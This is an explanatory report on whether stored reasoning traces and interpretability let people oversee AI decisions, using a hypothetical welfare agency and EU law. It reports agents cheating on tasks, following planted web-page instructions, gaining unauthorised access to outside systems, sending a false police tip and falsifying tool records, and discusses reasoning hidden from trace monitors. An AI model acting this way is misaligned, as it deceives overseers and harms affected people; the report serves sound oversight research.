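# Stored reasoning traces and interpretability as means of human oversight of AI decisions

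## What reasoning traces, interpretability and human oversight are

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes while it works towards an answer or an action. Many current AI models write one before they reply. An organisation that uses such a model can store the full text and have people read it only when there is a reason to, such as a complaint, an accident, an automatic warning or a random check. Interpretability is another way to learn why a model did what it did. Its methods inspect the numbers the model computes internally rather than the text it writes. Both could help people oversee AI decisions, which requires that they can find out what a system is doing, judge it and correct it.

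In a hypothetical case, a welfare agency uses a language model to decide a million benefit claims a month. For each claim, the model reads the application and its attachments, looks up the applicant's earnings in a government database, writes a reasoning trace, grants or refuses the benefit, and drafts a letter. The agency keeps a record of every claim, containing the trace, the inputs, the database queries and their results, the decision, the letter, and the model's version and settings. Staff read very few of these records. The agency is the deployer. The developer is a separate company that trained the model, runs it on its own servers, and holds its weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

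### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns every token of the text so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer recomputes each token's numbers from that token's own numbers and those of the tokens before it. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The model uses the activations at the top of the stack to compute a probability for every token it could write next, and the software picks one. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. The model then takes the whole sequence, including the new token, as input for the next forward pass, as *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes.

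Within this process, information moves up through the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but it can return to the bottom layers only as written text. If the top layers arrive at an intermediate result, such as that the applicant earned 1,430 euros last month, the model must write out that figure before the bottom layers can work with it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, therefore describes the trace as a form of working memory.

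Brown-Cohen and his co-authors define a model's opaque serial depth as the longest run of simple operations, each dependent on the one before, that it can carry out without passing through readable text. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the version with one billion weights and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion, each at the longest text it accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight operations to the smaller model's bound, because the model processes the extra text almost entirely in parallel. Writing each new token, however, involves another full pass through the model, so a trace of a thousand tokens gives it a thousand passes in a row, each able to build on what the earlier ones wrote.

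Developers train reasoning models specifically to use a reasoning trace. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, rewarding good final answers and leaving the trace ungraded, so training shapes the trace only by how well it helps the model reach a rewarded answer. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the trace may contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Older models that wrote out their steps only because a user asked revealed less, since training pushed those steps to look helpful and harmless, like everything else the model wrote.

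### More than a story told afterwards, less than a full account

A model writes a reasoning trace before it reaches a decision and computes every later token partly from that trace. The trace can therefore influence the decision, unlike the reasons an official writes a week after refusing a claim. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the trace to a person thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the thinking. Listening to such a person often, but not always, gives some insight into how they reason.

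A model runs a full pass through its layers to produce each token of a reasoning trace, but the trace records none of that computation. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined how a Claude model adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. Asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That explanation came after the answer, so it is weak evidence about traces, but similar gaps occur in reasoning that precedes an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then a few lines later adds up the sides using the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. Some computation outside the text must have supplied the 13. *Correct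 Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school mathematics, found that correct answers often came with invalid derivations, more so on harder problems, even though the experiment gave the models no reason to conceal anything.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what caused the model's decision. It does not require a record of every internal operation. For Barez and colleagues, a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) opposed an earlier round of this criticism in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, but their view of faithfulness is fairly close to that definition. They argue that some loss is inevitable when a trace compresses a computation spread across a whole network into a line of prose, so a missing detail does not by itself make the trace unfaithful.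 The two sides disagree about how to test for faithfulness.

Some omissions from a trace matter to the welfare agency and others don't. A trace that cites income above the limit can leave out how the model worked out the date format on a payslip without losing anything anyone needs. But if the applicant's surname changed the decision and the trace cites only income, the trace is misleading, even if every sentence in it is true. People do rely on traces in settings like this. Barez and colleagues had an AI model classify 1,000 research papers that use chains of thought. It classified 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, as resting central claims on the trace as an account of a model's real reasoning.

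### Two reasons why a trace can be informative

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect that reading traces will reveal something: necessity and propensity.

A model's architecture limits how many successive steps it can take in one pass, so on a task that needs more, it has to write down intermediate results or fail. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) recounts a 2022 experiment in which a written scratchpad restored a model's accuracy on multi-step arithmetic that it got wrong when it had to answer at once. The writing must also be legible, and the argument that it will be rests on training. Developers first train a model to predict text that people wrote, so it tends to use words with their usual meanings. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) bases its measure of unwritten reasoning on this point. It finds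 that in models with published weights, this measure has grown slowly and roughly in step with the number of layers. Designs that feed activations back into the model with no words in between could increase it greatly.

Propensity means that models often write down what they are doing out of habit, even when they don't need to. Researchers have caught models cheating on tasks, or following instructions planted in a web page, because the models wrote about it in their traces in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that habit is a weaker foundation for oversight than necessity. A model might learn to override the habit, and a clean trace on a task that required no writing is not strong evidence that nothing was wrong. Necessity doesn't guarantee a complete trace either, since a model that has to write down some of its reasoning may still keep the incriminating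 part in its activations.

Theory cannot tell the welfare agency how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. The Gemma figures are upper limits on sequential work and don't show how much reasoning fits within those limits. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* discusses a formal bound, but it does not constrain models at any text length a real machine could handle. Measurement is more useful. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reported tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working. The hardest would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. No model that AISI had tested earlier could solve problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes.

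Comparing a few figures with an income threshold is probably much easier than that. For most claims, then, the agency cannot assume that the model had to write the real grounds of its decision in the trace, and must rely mainly on the model's propensity to do so. However, the model cannot learn the applicant's earnings without querying the database, and that query is recorded whatever the trace contains. Oversight through traces is also unlikely to improve by itself. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up.

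### What interpretability inspects, and who can use it

Interpretability starts from a model's activations. A researcher may train a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from them, trace how internal components led to an output, or alter some activations and watch what changes. Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When its researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model had evidently used the state as an intermediate step, which reading its text alone could not have established. In March 2025, it took Anthropic a few hours of human effort to understand the computation behind a prompt of a few dozen words, and its method captured only a fraction of that computation. Such methods also require access to the activations, which in practice means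 access to the weights. The developer has these, as does anyone who runs a model with published weights on their own machines. The welfare agency sends claims to the developer's servers and receives only text back, so it would have to ask the developer to examine the activations or to let an outside evaluator do so.

Different people may see different versions of a reasoning trace. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) rank what an overseer may see by its distance from the model's computation: the internals, the raw trace, a processed trace that the provider has summarised or filtered, and the explanation that an interface shows its user. Information can be lost at each step. A summary may omit hesitations and reversals that would help a reader judge how sure the model was, and it may be more coherent than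 the original trace. If the developer passes on only summaries, the agency's archive may look complete but will contain no raw traces.

Storing a trace, even a raw one, means only that somebody can read it. Monitorability is the further property of whether the reader can tell from the available evidence that a model is misbehaving, and it depends on the reader as well as the text. Li and colleagues describe a model that claimed to have found a memory error in a piece of code. A jury of AI models, given the code, the trace and a reference answer, unanimously accepted the analysis, but human reviewers rejected it as technically wrong.

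### Three forms of human oversight

In the strictest form of oversight, the model only proposes decisions, and an official must review and approve each one before it takes effect. At ten minutes a claim, reviewing a million claims a month takes about 167,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than a thousand people.

In live monitoring, a program reads along while the model works. This monitor is typically another advanced AI model (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026), and it may review the model's actions, its trace or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). When it flags something, the system can block the response, substitute a safer one or pass the case to a person. The welfare agency could hold back a suspicious refusal before the letter goes out. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*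 (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), such monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that AI developers run inside their own companies. People see only what the monitor sends them, so the extent of human oversight depends on what it flags and what they do next.

The welfare agency uses selective review: it keeps records and staff consult them when needed, after the decision has been made. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, a report that AISI published in May 2026, count incident investigation as part of oversight, alongside audits of a model before its release and monitoring while it runs. Through selective review, the agency cannot prevent the first wrongful refusal, but it can reverse it, find other applicants affected by the same fault, and gather grounds to change or withdraw the model, provided that someone opens the right record and the record contains what they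 need. The agency can also combine forms of oversight. For example, staff can use a monitor's flags to choose which stored records to read, or officials might approve every refusal in person but let grants go out unread.

An agency may store every reasoning trace but read only a few. Whether humans then have real oversight of its decisions depends on what the agency misses by reading so few, and on how far the traces can be trusted when compared with what interpretability methods show about the model's internal workings.

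## Setting the standard: when human review counts as oversight

To judge its scheme, the welfare agency needs a standard that separates oversight from the mere presence of a person. Much of that standard comes from European Union law, and the rest comes from research on people who supervise automated systems. The AI Act, a regulation on AI systems of all kinds, describes what the people overseeing a risky system must be able to do, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine takes alone. Together, the law and the research yield four tests. The overseer must be able to see what matters about a decision, understand it, and act in time, and must have the authority to change or stop the decision.

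An arrangement can pass some of these tests and fail others. An official who reads that an applicant earned 1,430 euros but cannot open the payslip does not have enough information to check the figure. A colleague who has the whole file but does not know what the model tends to get wrong may understand little of it. A reviewer who finds the mistake after the applicant has lost her flat is too late. A reviewer who needs a manager's consent whenever they depart from the model's answer may find the mistake in time and still have to let the refusal stand.

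### The overseer in the AI Act

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed by use in Annex III. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, points out that the list includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits and whether to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The agency's model is one of these systems.

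Article 14 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly with whatever tools exist for that. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must be free to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

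None of this requires an official to approve every benefit decision. The Act requires individual confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. In all other cases, oversight must be commensurate with the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The agency could argue that a live monitor, a stop button and selective review are enough for grants. That argument would be harder to make for refusals that leave people without income. The word "reverse" slightly supports the agency's case, since a decision can be reversed only after it has been made.

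Oversight is also meant to supplement other protections. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on risk management, data governance, record keeping and accuracy. An agency therefore could not defend a model that often misreads payslips by pointing to the officials who review its decisions.

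As a deployer, the agency has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs, and tell applicants that it is using such a system on them. If the agency has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the regulator. The article sets no minimum time per case, but an official with thirty seconds for each file hardly has the necessary support. An agency that itself adapts a general-purpose model for benefit decisions may also count as the provider, and would then have to meet Article 14 too.

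### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of these duties do not bind the agency yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 14 and 26, among others. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the regulation changed only certain provisions and kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026.

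| Rule | What it requires | Position of the welfare agency |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No significant decision by machine alone, unless an exception applies | Binding now |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation for the person affected | Formally applicable since 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect before 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can oversee | 2 December 2027 for new systems |
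| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent overseers, monitoring, suspension | 2 December 2027 for new systems |

The amending regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, applies the Act to systems already in service on 2 December 2027 only once their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the agency launches its model now and doesn't significantly change its design, it could have no binding Article 14 duty for more than three and a half years.

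The lawmakers justified the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national regulators were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the awaited standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerns quality management. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard for how much oversight is enough.

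Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Lawmakers did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027. The long transition for existing systems also refers to "this Regulation" as a whole, which, read literally, includes Article 86. An applicant who demanded an explanation today would have an arguable but uncertain claim under Article 86 and a stronger one under the GDPR.

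### "Meaningful" involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing a benefit does. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that authorise such decisions and lay down suitable safeguards. A public agency will normally need a law of that kind.

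An organisation could try to get around the word "solely" in Article 22 by employing a clerk who clicks "approve" on everything. The EU's data protection authorities ruled this out in guidelines revised in 2018, which require human involvement to be meaningful and not just a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Wendehorst and Dorffner describe the condition as training plus the power to depart from what the machine proposes. They add that, on a widespread view, Article 22 ceased to apply once a person's involvement ensured a check of the individual case. On that view, the article did not cover decisions by a clerk who checked each case but trusted the machine too much.

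The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving such a score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank's choice draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant might have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making the decision and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

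The ruling matters to the agency even if an official reviews the model's recommendation before the letter is sent. If that official relies heavily on the recommendation, a court may treat it as the decision. How much reliance is too much depends on the facts of each case. Refusals that no official reads before they are sent are solely automated when they take effect, and reading the record a month later does not change that. Later review still has legal value, because the chance to obtain human intervention and contest the decision is among the safeguards that an authorising law should provide.

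Wendehorst and Dorffner, writing before the postponement, conclude that the AI Act's right to an explanation reaches somewhat further than Article 22 and covers any use of a system that by its nature can substantially influence the outcome. They add that the deployer of a high-risk system cannot escape the duty to explain by claiming that it used the system only for minor preparatory work in the case at hand.

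In February 2025, the Court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as poor. She invoked her right under Article 15 of the GDPR to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would suffice. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company considered some of the information a trade secret, it had to submit that information to the authority or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

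The agency probably could not satisfy the ruling by sending an applicant forty pages of raw reasoning trace. Because the explanation must concern the principles *actually* applied, faithfulness is a legal question as well as a technical one. A summary of a trace that omits the influence of the applicant's surname would misstate the principles applied in her case. The agency could answer the Court's "different data" question without relying on the trace, by running the claim several times with another surname and comparing the results.

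### Why a person in the process may change little

Both laws assume that suitable people, given suitable powers, will catch a system's mistakes. Ben Green (2021) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He compared 41 policies with research on how people work with algorithms in government and elsewhere, and found that the vast majority of that research suggests people cannot provide the protection against errors, bias and inflexibility that the policies promise. He also argues that the policies do harm because they legitimize flawed systems overseen by people with little real control, give agencies a false sense of security about adopting algorithms, and let vendors and policymakers shift the blame when the algorithms fail.

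Experiments on automation bias support the first half of his case. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people carry out a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right and some without one. When the aid failed to announce an event, the people using it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, while those working from the instruments alone missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though their instruments correctly showed otherwise.

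Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. In medicine more broadly, a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, *Automation Bias* (2012), pooled several trials and found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent compared with no advice.

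Evidence from public administration is less one-sided. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is evidence against any special deference to machines, but officials who defer equally to experts and algorithms will still let the algorithm's errors through.

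*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) responds to this pessimism by naming four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Knowledge corresponds to the tests of seeing and understanding, and causal power to the tests of acting in time and having authority. The other two conditions concern the overseers themselves. An official at the end of a ten-hour shift, or one whose manager counts closed cases, may formally pass the four tests and still approve refusals without properly reviewing them.

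On this view, many oversight failures show that a condition was missing, and agencies can supply it. But meeting the four tests, though necessary for oversight, doesn't guarantee that it works. In the mammography experiment, the radiologists had the image in front of them, years of training and complete freedom to disagree, and the best of them still got more than half the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Article 14 doesn't close this gap, since it requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, and an official may know about the bias and still be swayed by it.

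The agency can test its staff by slipping claims with known errors into their queue and counting how many they catch. If they caught only half, the agency could not cite their approval as a reason to trust the model. A checklist would confirm only that the override button exists. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before it starts using one.

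### What an unread record can and cannot do

Suppose the model refuses a claim because it looked up the earnings of someone with the same name, and nobody opens the record. The record contains the database query, so an official could see the mistake, and the trace may make it easier to understand. But until someone reads them, nobody has seen or understood the mistake, and the record can at most make it possible to meet those two tests. Stored text cannot meet the other two, acting in time and having authority, because they depend on the agency's staff and procedures.

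If the applicant complains after three weeks, an official can open the record, find the mix-up and reverse the refusal. Whether the reversal comes in time depends on the harm. Back payment covers most of the loss for someone with savings, but it does not undo an eviction. The agency could set its deadlines according to the harm a wrong refusal would cause. If an applicant has no other income, it could hold the refusal letter until an official has read the file. If the agency refused a fifth of its million monthly claims, spending ten minutes reading each refusal would take about 33,000 hours a month, or about 200 full-time staff. Sending officials only the refusals that a monitor flags would require fewer staff, but the rest would go out unread.

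Accountability is a separate matter, and an unread record is much more useful for it. A court that hears a discrimination claim a year after the refusal letter went out needs to know whether the surname influenced the decision, and whether the fault lay in the agency's instructions, the database or the developer's model. The record can still provide evidence on both questions.

In *Suspicious Minds*, published on the legal affairs site Lawfare in November, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that these systems must not become harder to scrutinise as they become more capable. They begin with that summer's incidents, in which AI agents from several leading companies gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems and one set of agents sent a false tip to a police department. The same concern applies to the agency, though its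 case is less dramatic. If its traces stop reflecting how the model decides, the agency could keep every file and still be unable to answer the court's question about the surname.

Accountability does not always require knowing why a model made a decision. If an applicant met the income limit and was wrongly refused, a court can order the agency to pay her without establishing why the model got it wrong. Statistics can also show that applicants with certain surnames fare worse. The case for scrutable AI is strongest where the law depends on reasons or fault, as when the agency and the developer blame each other.

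Reversing one refusal doesn't correct the system, because the faulty lookup remains in place for the next applicant with a common name. Someone has to notice the pattern across many claims, trace it to the way the model queries the database, and change the instructions or suspend the model. The official who handles complaints probably has the authority to pay one applicant but not to change the system. The agency's managers can suspend the model, but only the developer can retrain it. The four tests therefore apply again, to different people and on a different timescale. At a million claims a month, a fault that affects one claim in a thousand produces a thousand wrong decisions a month. If the complaints office reports to the managers only once a quarter, three thousand can accumulate between reports.

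## Keeping a complete and trustworthy record

An official who opens a record months after a refusal may know nothing about the case. The agency therefore has to store enough for that official to reconstruct the decision, from the application to the refusal letter, and has to be able to show that nobody has changed the record since.

### What a stranger needs

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses "log" to mean any records generated by the use of an AI system, including the model's inputs and outputs, its exchanges with tools such as databases, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. The questions the welfare agency can't answer will depend on which of these records are missing.

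| Item in the record | Question that stays open without it |
|---|---|
| Application and attachments, as the model received them | Was the payslip missing, or did the model misread it? |
| System prompt, the standing instructions that go with every claim | Did the agency's own instructions cause the refusal? |
| Raw reasoning trace | What grounds did the model write down before it decided? |
| Tool calls and their results | Whose earnings did the database return? |
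| Memory, meaning notes the model carries from one claim to the next | Did something from another person's claim affect this one? |
| Messages between agents, if several share the work | Which of them introduced the mistake? |
| A timestamp for each action | Did the applicant's correction arrive before the decision or after it? |
| Exact model version and sampling settings | Which other claims did the same system decide, and can anyone rerun this one? |

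The first row includes the words "as the model received them" because ordinary software, called scaffolding, combines the instructions, the application and the database results into a single text. If the scaffolding passes on only the first 20 pages of a 40-page attachment and the agency stores the original file, an official could blame the model for ignoring page 31, which it never received. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends storing the inputs and outputs of every component so that investigators can see how each contributed to an incident.

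They also match each item to the types of cause it can reveal: flaws in the system's design, conditions around it, and errors in how the model handled the task. A system prompt can reveal only design flaws, and an outside document only surrounding conditions. The reasoning trace, the model's actions and the metadata can each reveal all three. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds that an agent's intentions often appear in its reasoning before they appear in its actions.

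Memory may become the hardest part of the record to keep in a useful form. Today's systems mostly store their notes as text, but Taylor, first author of AISI's *Loss of Oversight*, warns in a summary of that report that future systems might store memories as lists of numbers. The agency could archive these lists, but its officials could not read them.

### Raw, summarised and encrypted traces

A raw trace contains every token the model wrote while reasoning. A summarised trace is a shorter version written by another model. An encrypted trace contains the full reasoning, but only the holder of the key, normally the developer, can read it.

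The standard APIs of three large American developers do not provide raw reasoning traces, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's guide to reasoning models and Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers models up to Gemini 3.5.

| Developer | Raw trace | Summary | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | On request for the newest models | With every trace |
| OpenAI | No | On request | By default if OpenAI does not store the response |
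| Google | No | On request | With every trace |

An agency that keeps the default settings may therefore archive a million decisions a month with no readable reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes discovering this by accident when he opened the session files that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his computer and found a 600-character encrypted signature and no text. He reports that access to the full reasoning requires an enterprise agreement, so the agency should ask about it before signing a contract.

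Switching on summaries helps, but the agency cannot check them against the original reasoning. Anthropic states that a different model writes the summary and that it preserves the key ideas. If the summary left out a single mention of the applicant's surname, nobody at the agency would notice. Some of Anthropic's models also write progress updates between tool calls for the person watching. With summaries on, these updates look the same as summarised reasoning, so an official could mistake one for the grounds of a decision.

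The encrypted copy exists so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning in a later request. It could serve as evidence only if the developer still had the key and either agreed to decrypt the text or was ordered to by a court. A contract could settle these terms in advance.

Changing models can also change what the agency stores. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. A deployer that upgraded without checking its archive would have started storing summaries instead of raw traces. The agency could avoid these problems by running a model with published weights on its own machines and saving every token, but it would have to maintain those machines and might have to accept a less capable model.

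### Making changes detectable

The agency needs to protect its records from both its staff and the model. A clerk might want to hide a wrongful refusal, and an AI agent with access to its own logs might alter them.

Append-only storage accepts new entries but offers no way to edit or delete old ones. Administrators can sometimes get around this restriction, so it helps to chain the entries together with hashes. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if the data change. Each entry's hash is computed from the entry and the previous entry's hash.

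A toy version computes each new hash by multiplying the previous hash (zero at the start) by 7, adding the number in the new entry, and keeping the last three digits. Suppose the model found earnings of 1,130 euros, below the limit of 1,200, and wrongly refused the claim.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings found | 1,130 | 0 × 7 + 1,130 = 1,130 | 130 |
| Income limit | 1,200 | 130 × 7 + 1,200 = 2,110 | 110 |
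| Benefit paid | 0 | 110 × 7 + 0 = 770 | 770 |

A clerk later changes the earnings to 1,430 so that the refusal looks correct. The first hash should now be 430, but the record shows 130. If the clerk corrects that too, the second hash becomes wrong, because 430 × 7 + 1,200 is 4,210 and the hash should now be 210. The clerk has to recompute every later entry and gets a final hash of 470.

A clerk who controls the whole archive can do that, and the new chain will be consistent. To make such changes detectable, the agency can send the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside body, such as the state audit office, every night. If the audit office holds 770 and the archive now gives 470, the mismatch exposes the alteration. The entry count also reveals whether someone has cut entries off the end, which would leave a shorter but valid chain. The toy formula is easy to cheat, since earnings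 of 2,130 would give the same hash as 1,130. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed so that nobody can find such a substitute.

A hash chain shows that an entry has not changed since it was written, but it cannot show that the entry was true. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the July 2026 incident and found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool records that AI agents had falsified as they worked. A hash chain would have preserved those records along with the genuine ones.

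The recording software therefore has to run outside the agent's environment. The agency could route every database query through a separate program that logs the query, fetches the reply, and logs the reply before passing it to the model. The model's account would have no access to the archive, and the logging program could add entries but not change them. If another ministry runs the earnings database and keeps its own access log, the agency can compare the two logs each month.

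### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems but does not mention reasoning text. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. These are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

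The agency has no such list to follow. It could probably comply without storing any reasoning, as long as its other logs allowed it to spot risks. The word "events" in Article 12 more naturally means queries, errors and decisions, and nothing in the biometric list resembles a reason. Article 12 could still be read to cover traces, because the logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose, and a trace may be the only place where reliance on a surname shows up.

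Two further articles set retention periods: Article 19 for providers (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*) and Article 26 for deployers. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

Under that condition, the agency has no duty to keep a raw trace that never leaves the developer's servers. The developer might have that duty under Article 19 if it is also the provider of the high-risk system and the trace counts as a log. But if the agency counts as the provider, neither article clearly obliges anyone to keep the raw trace.

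The provider must at least explain to the deployer how to collect, store and interpret the logs, as the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen notes. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties along with those on oversight, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The GDPR has no comparable logging rule, but the agency could hardly give an applicant the explanation it owes her under that law if it had kept no record of how it reached the decision.

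### How long to keep it

Six months is too short for some of the disputes the agency can expect. If an applicant brought a discrimination claim a year after her refusal, the agency would already have lawfully deleted the evidence. Because the Act requires a period that suits the system's purpose, the agency has good reason to keep records of refusals until the time limits for appeals and court claims have passed.

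Keeping a complete record can conflict with privacy. The GDPR allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and a benefit file may contain payslips, rent arrears and a diagnosis. The trace can add guesses to these. If the model speculates that a gap in someone's employment was due to illness, the agency stores an unconfirmed claim about that person's health.

Ezell and colleagues propose storing complete logs for a default period, extending it when needed for an investigation, and choosing longer periods where incidents are more likely or more severe. The agency could, for example, keep logs of granted claims for six months and refused claims for several years, and stop deleting logs as soon as someone complains. Storage space is a minor obstacle. If an average record ran to 10,000 tokens, or about 40 kilobytes of text, a million claims a month would produce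 about 40 gigabytes before scanned attachments, and an ordinary laptop can hold that much.

The agency can delete an applicant's text even though its storage is append-only. It encrypts each applicant's text with a separate key and puts only the hash of the encrypted text into the chain. When the retention period ends, it destroys the key, which makes the text unreadable and leaves the chain intact.

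Trade secrecy affects mainly the raw trace, because a competitor could train its own model on large numbers of traces, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI describes some of its limits on reusing encrypted reasoning as safeguards against distillation, and Anthropic states that summarising prevents misuse. These concerns justify withholding raw traces from the public and from rivals, but they apply much less to a judge or auditor who needs to read one trace. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice's approach to trade secrets was disclosure to the court or authority, which would suit this situation well.

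Stored reasoning traces can support oversight only if they still exist when a decision is reviewed. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. An agency might sign one to protect its applicants, but the encrypted copy in its own archive would then be the only copy of the reasoning. A better contract would require the developer to keep the raw traces for refused applications until the appeal period ends, and to release them to courts and auditors.

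### What the agency can rerun

An official can do some checks without the model, such as looking up the earnings again, comparing the name and date of birth, and recalculating the entitlement. These checks are enough to show that the model used the wrong person's income.

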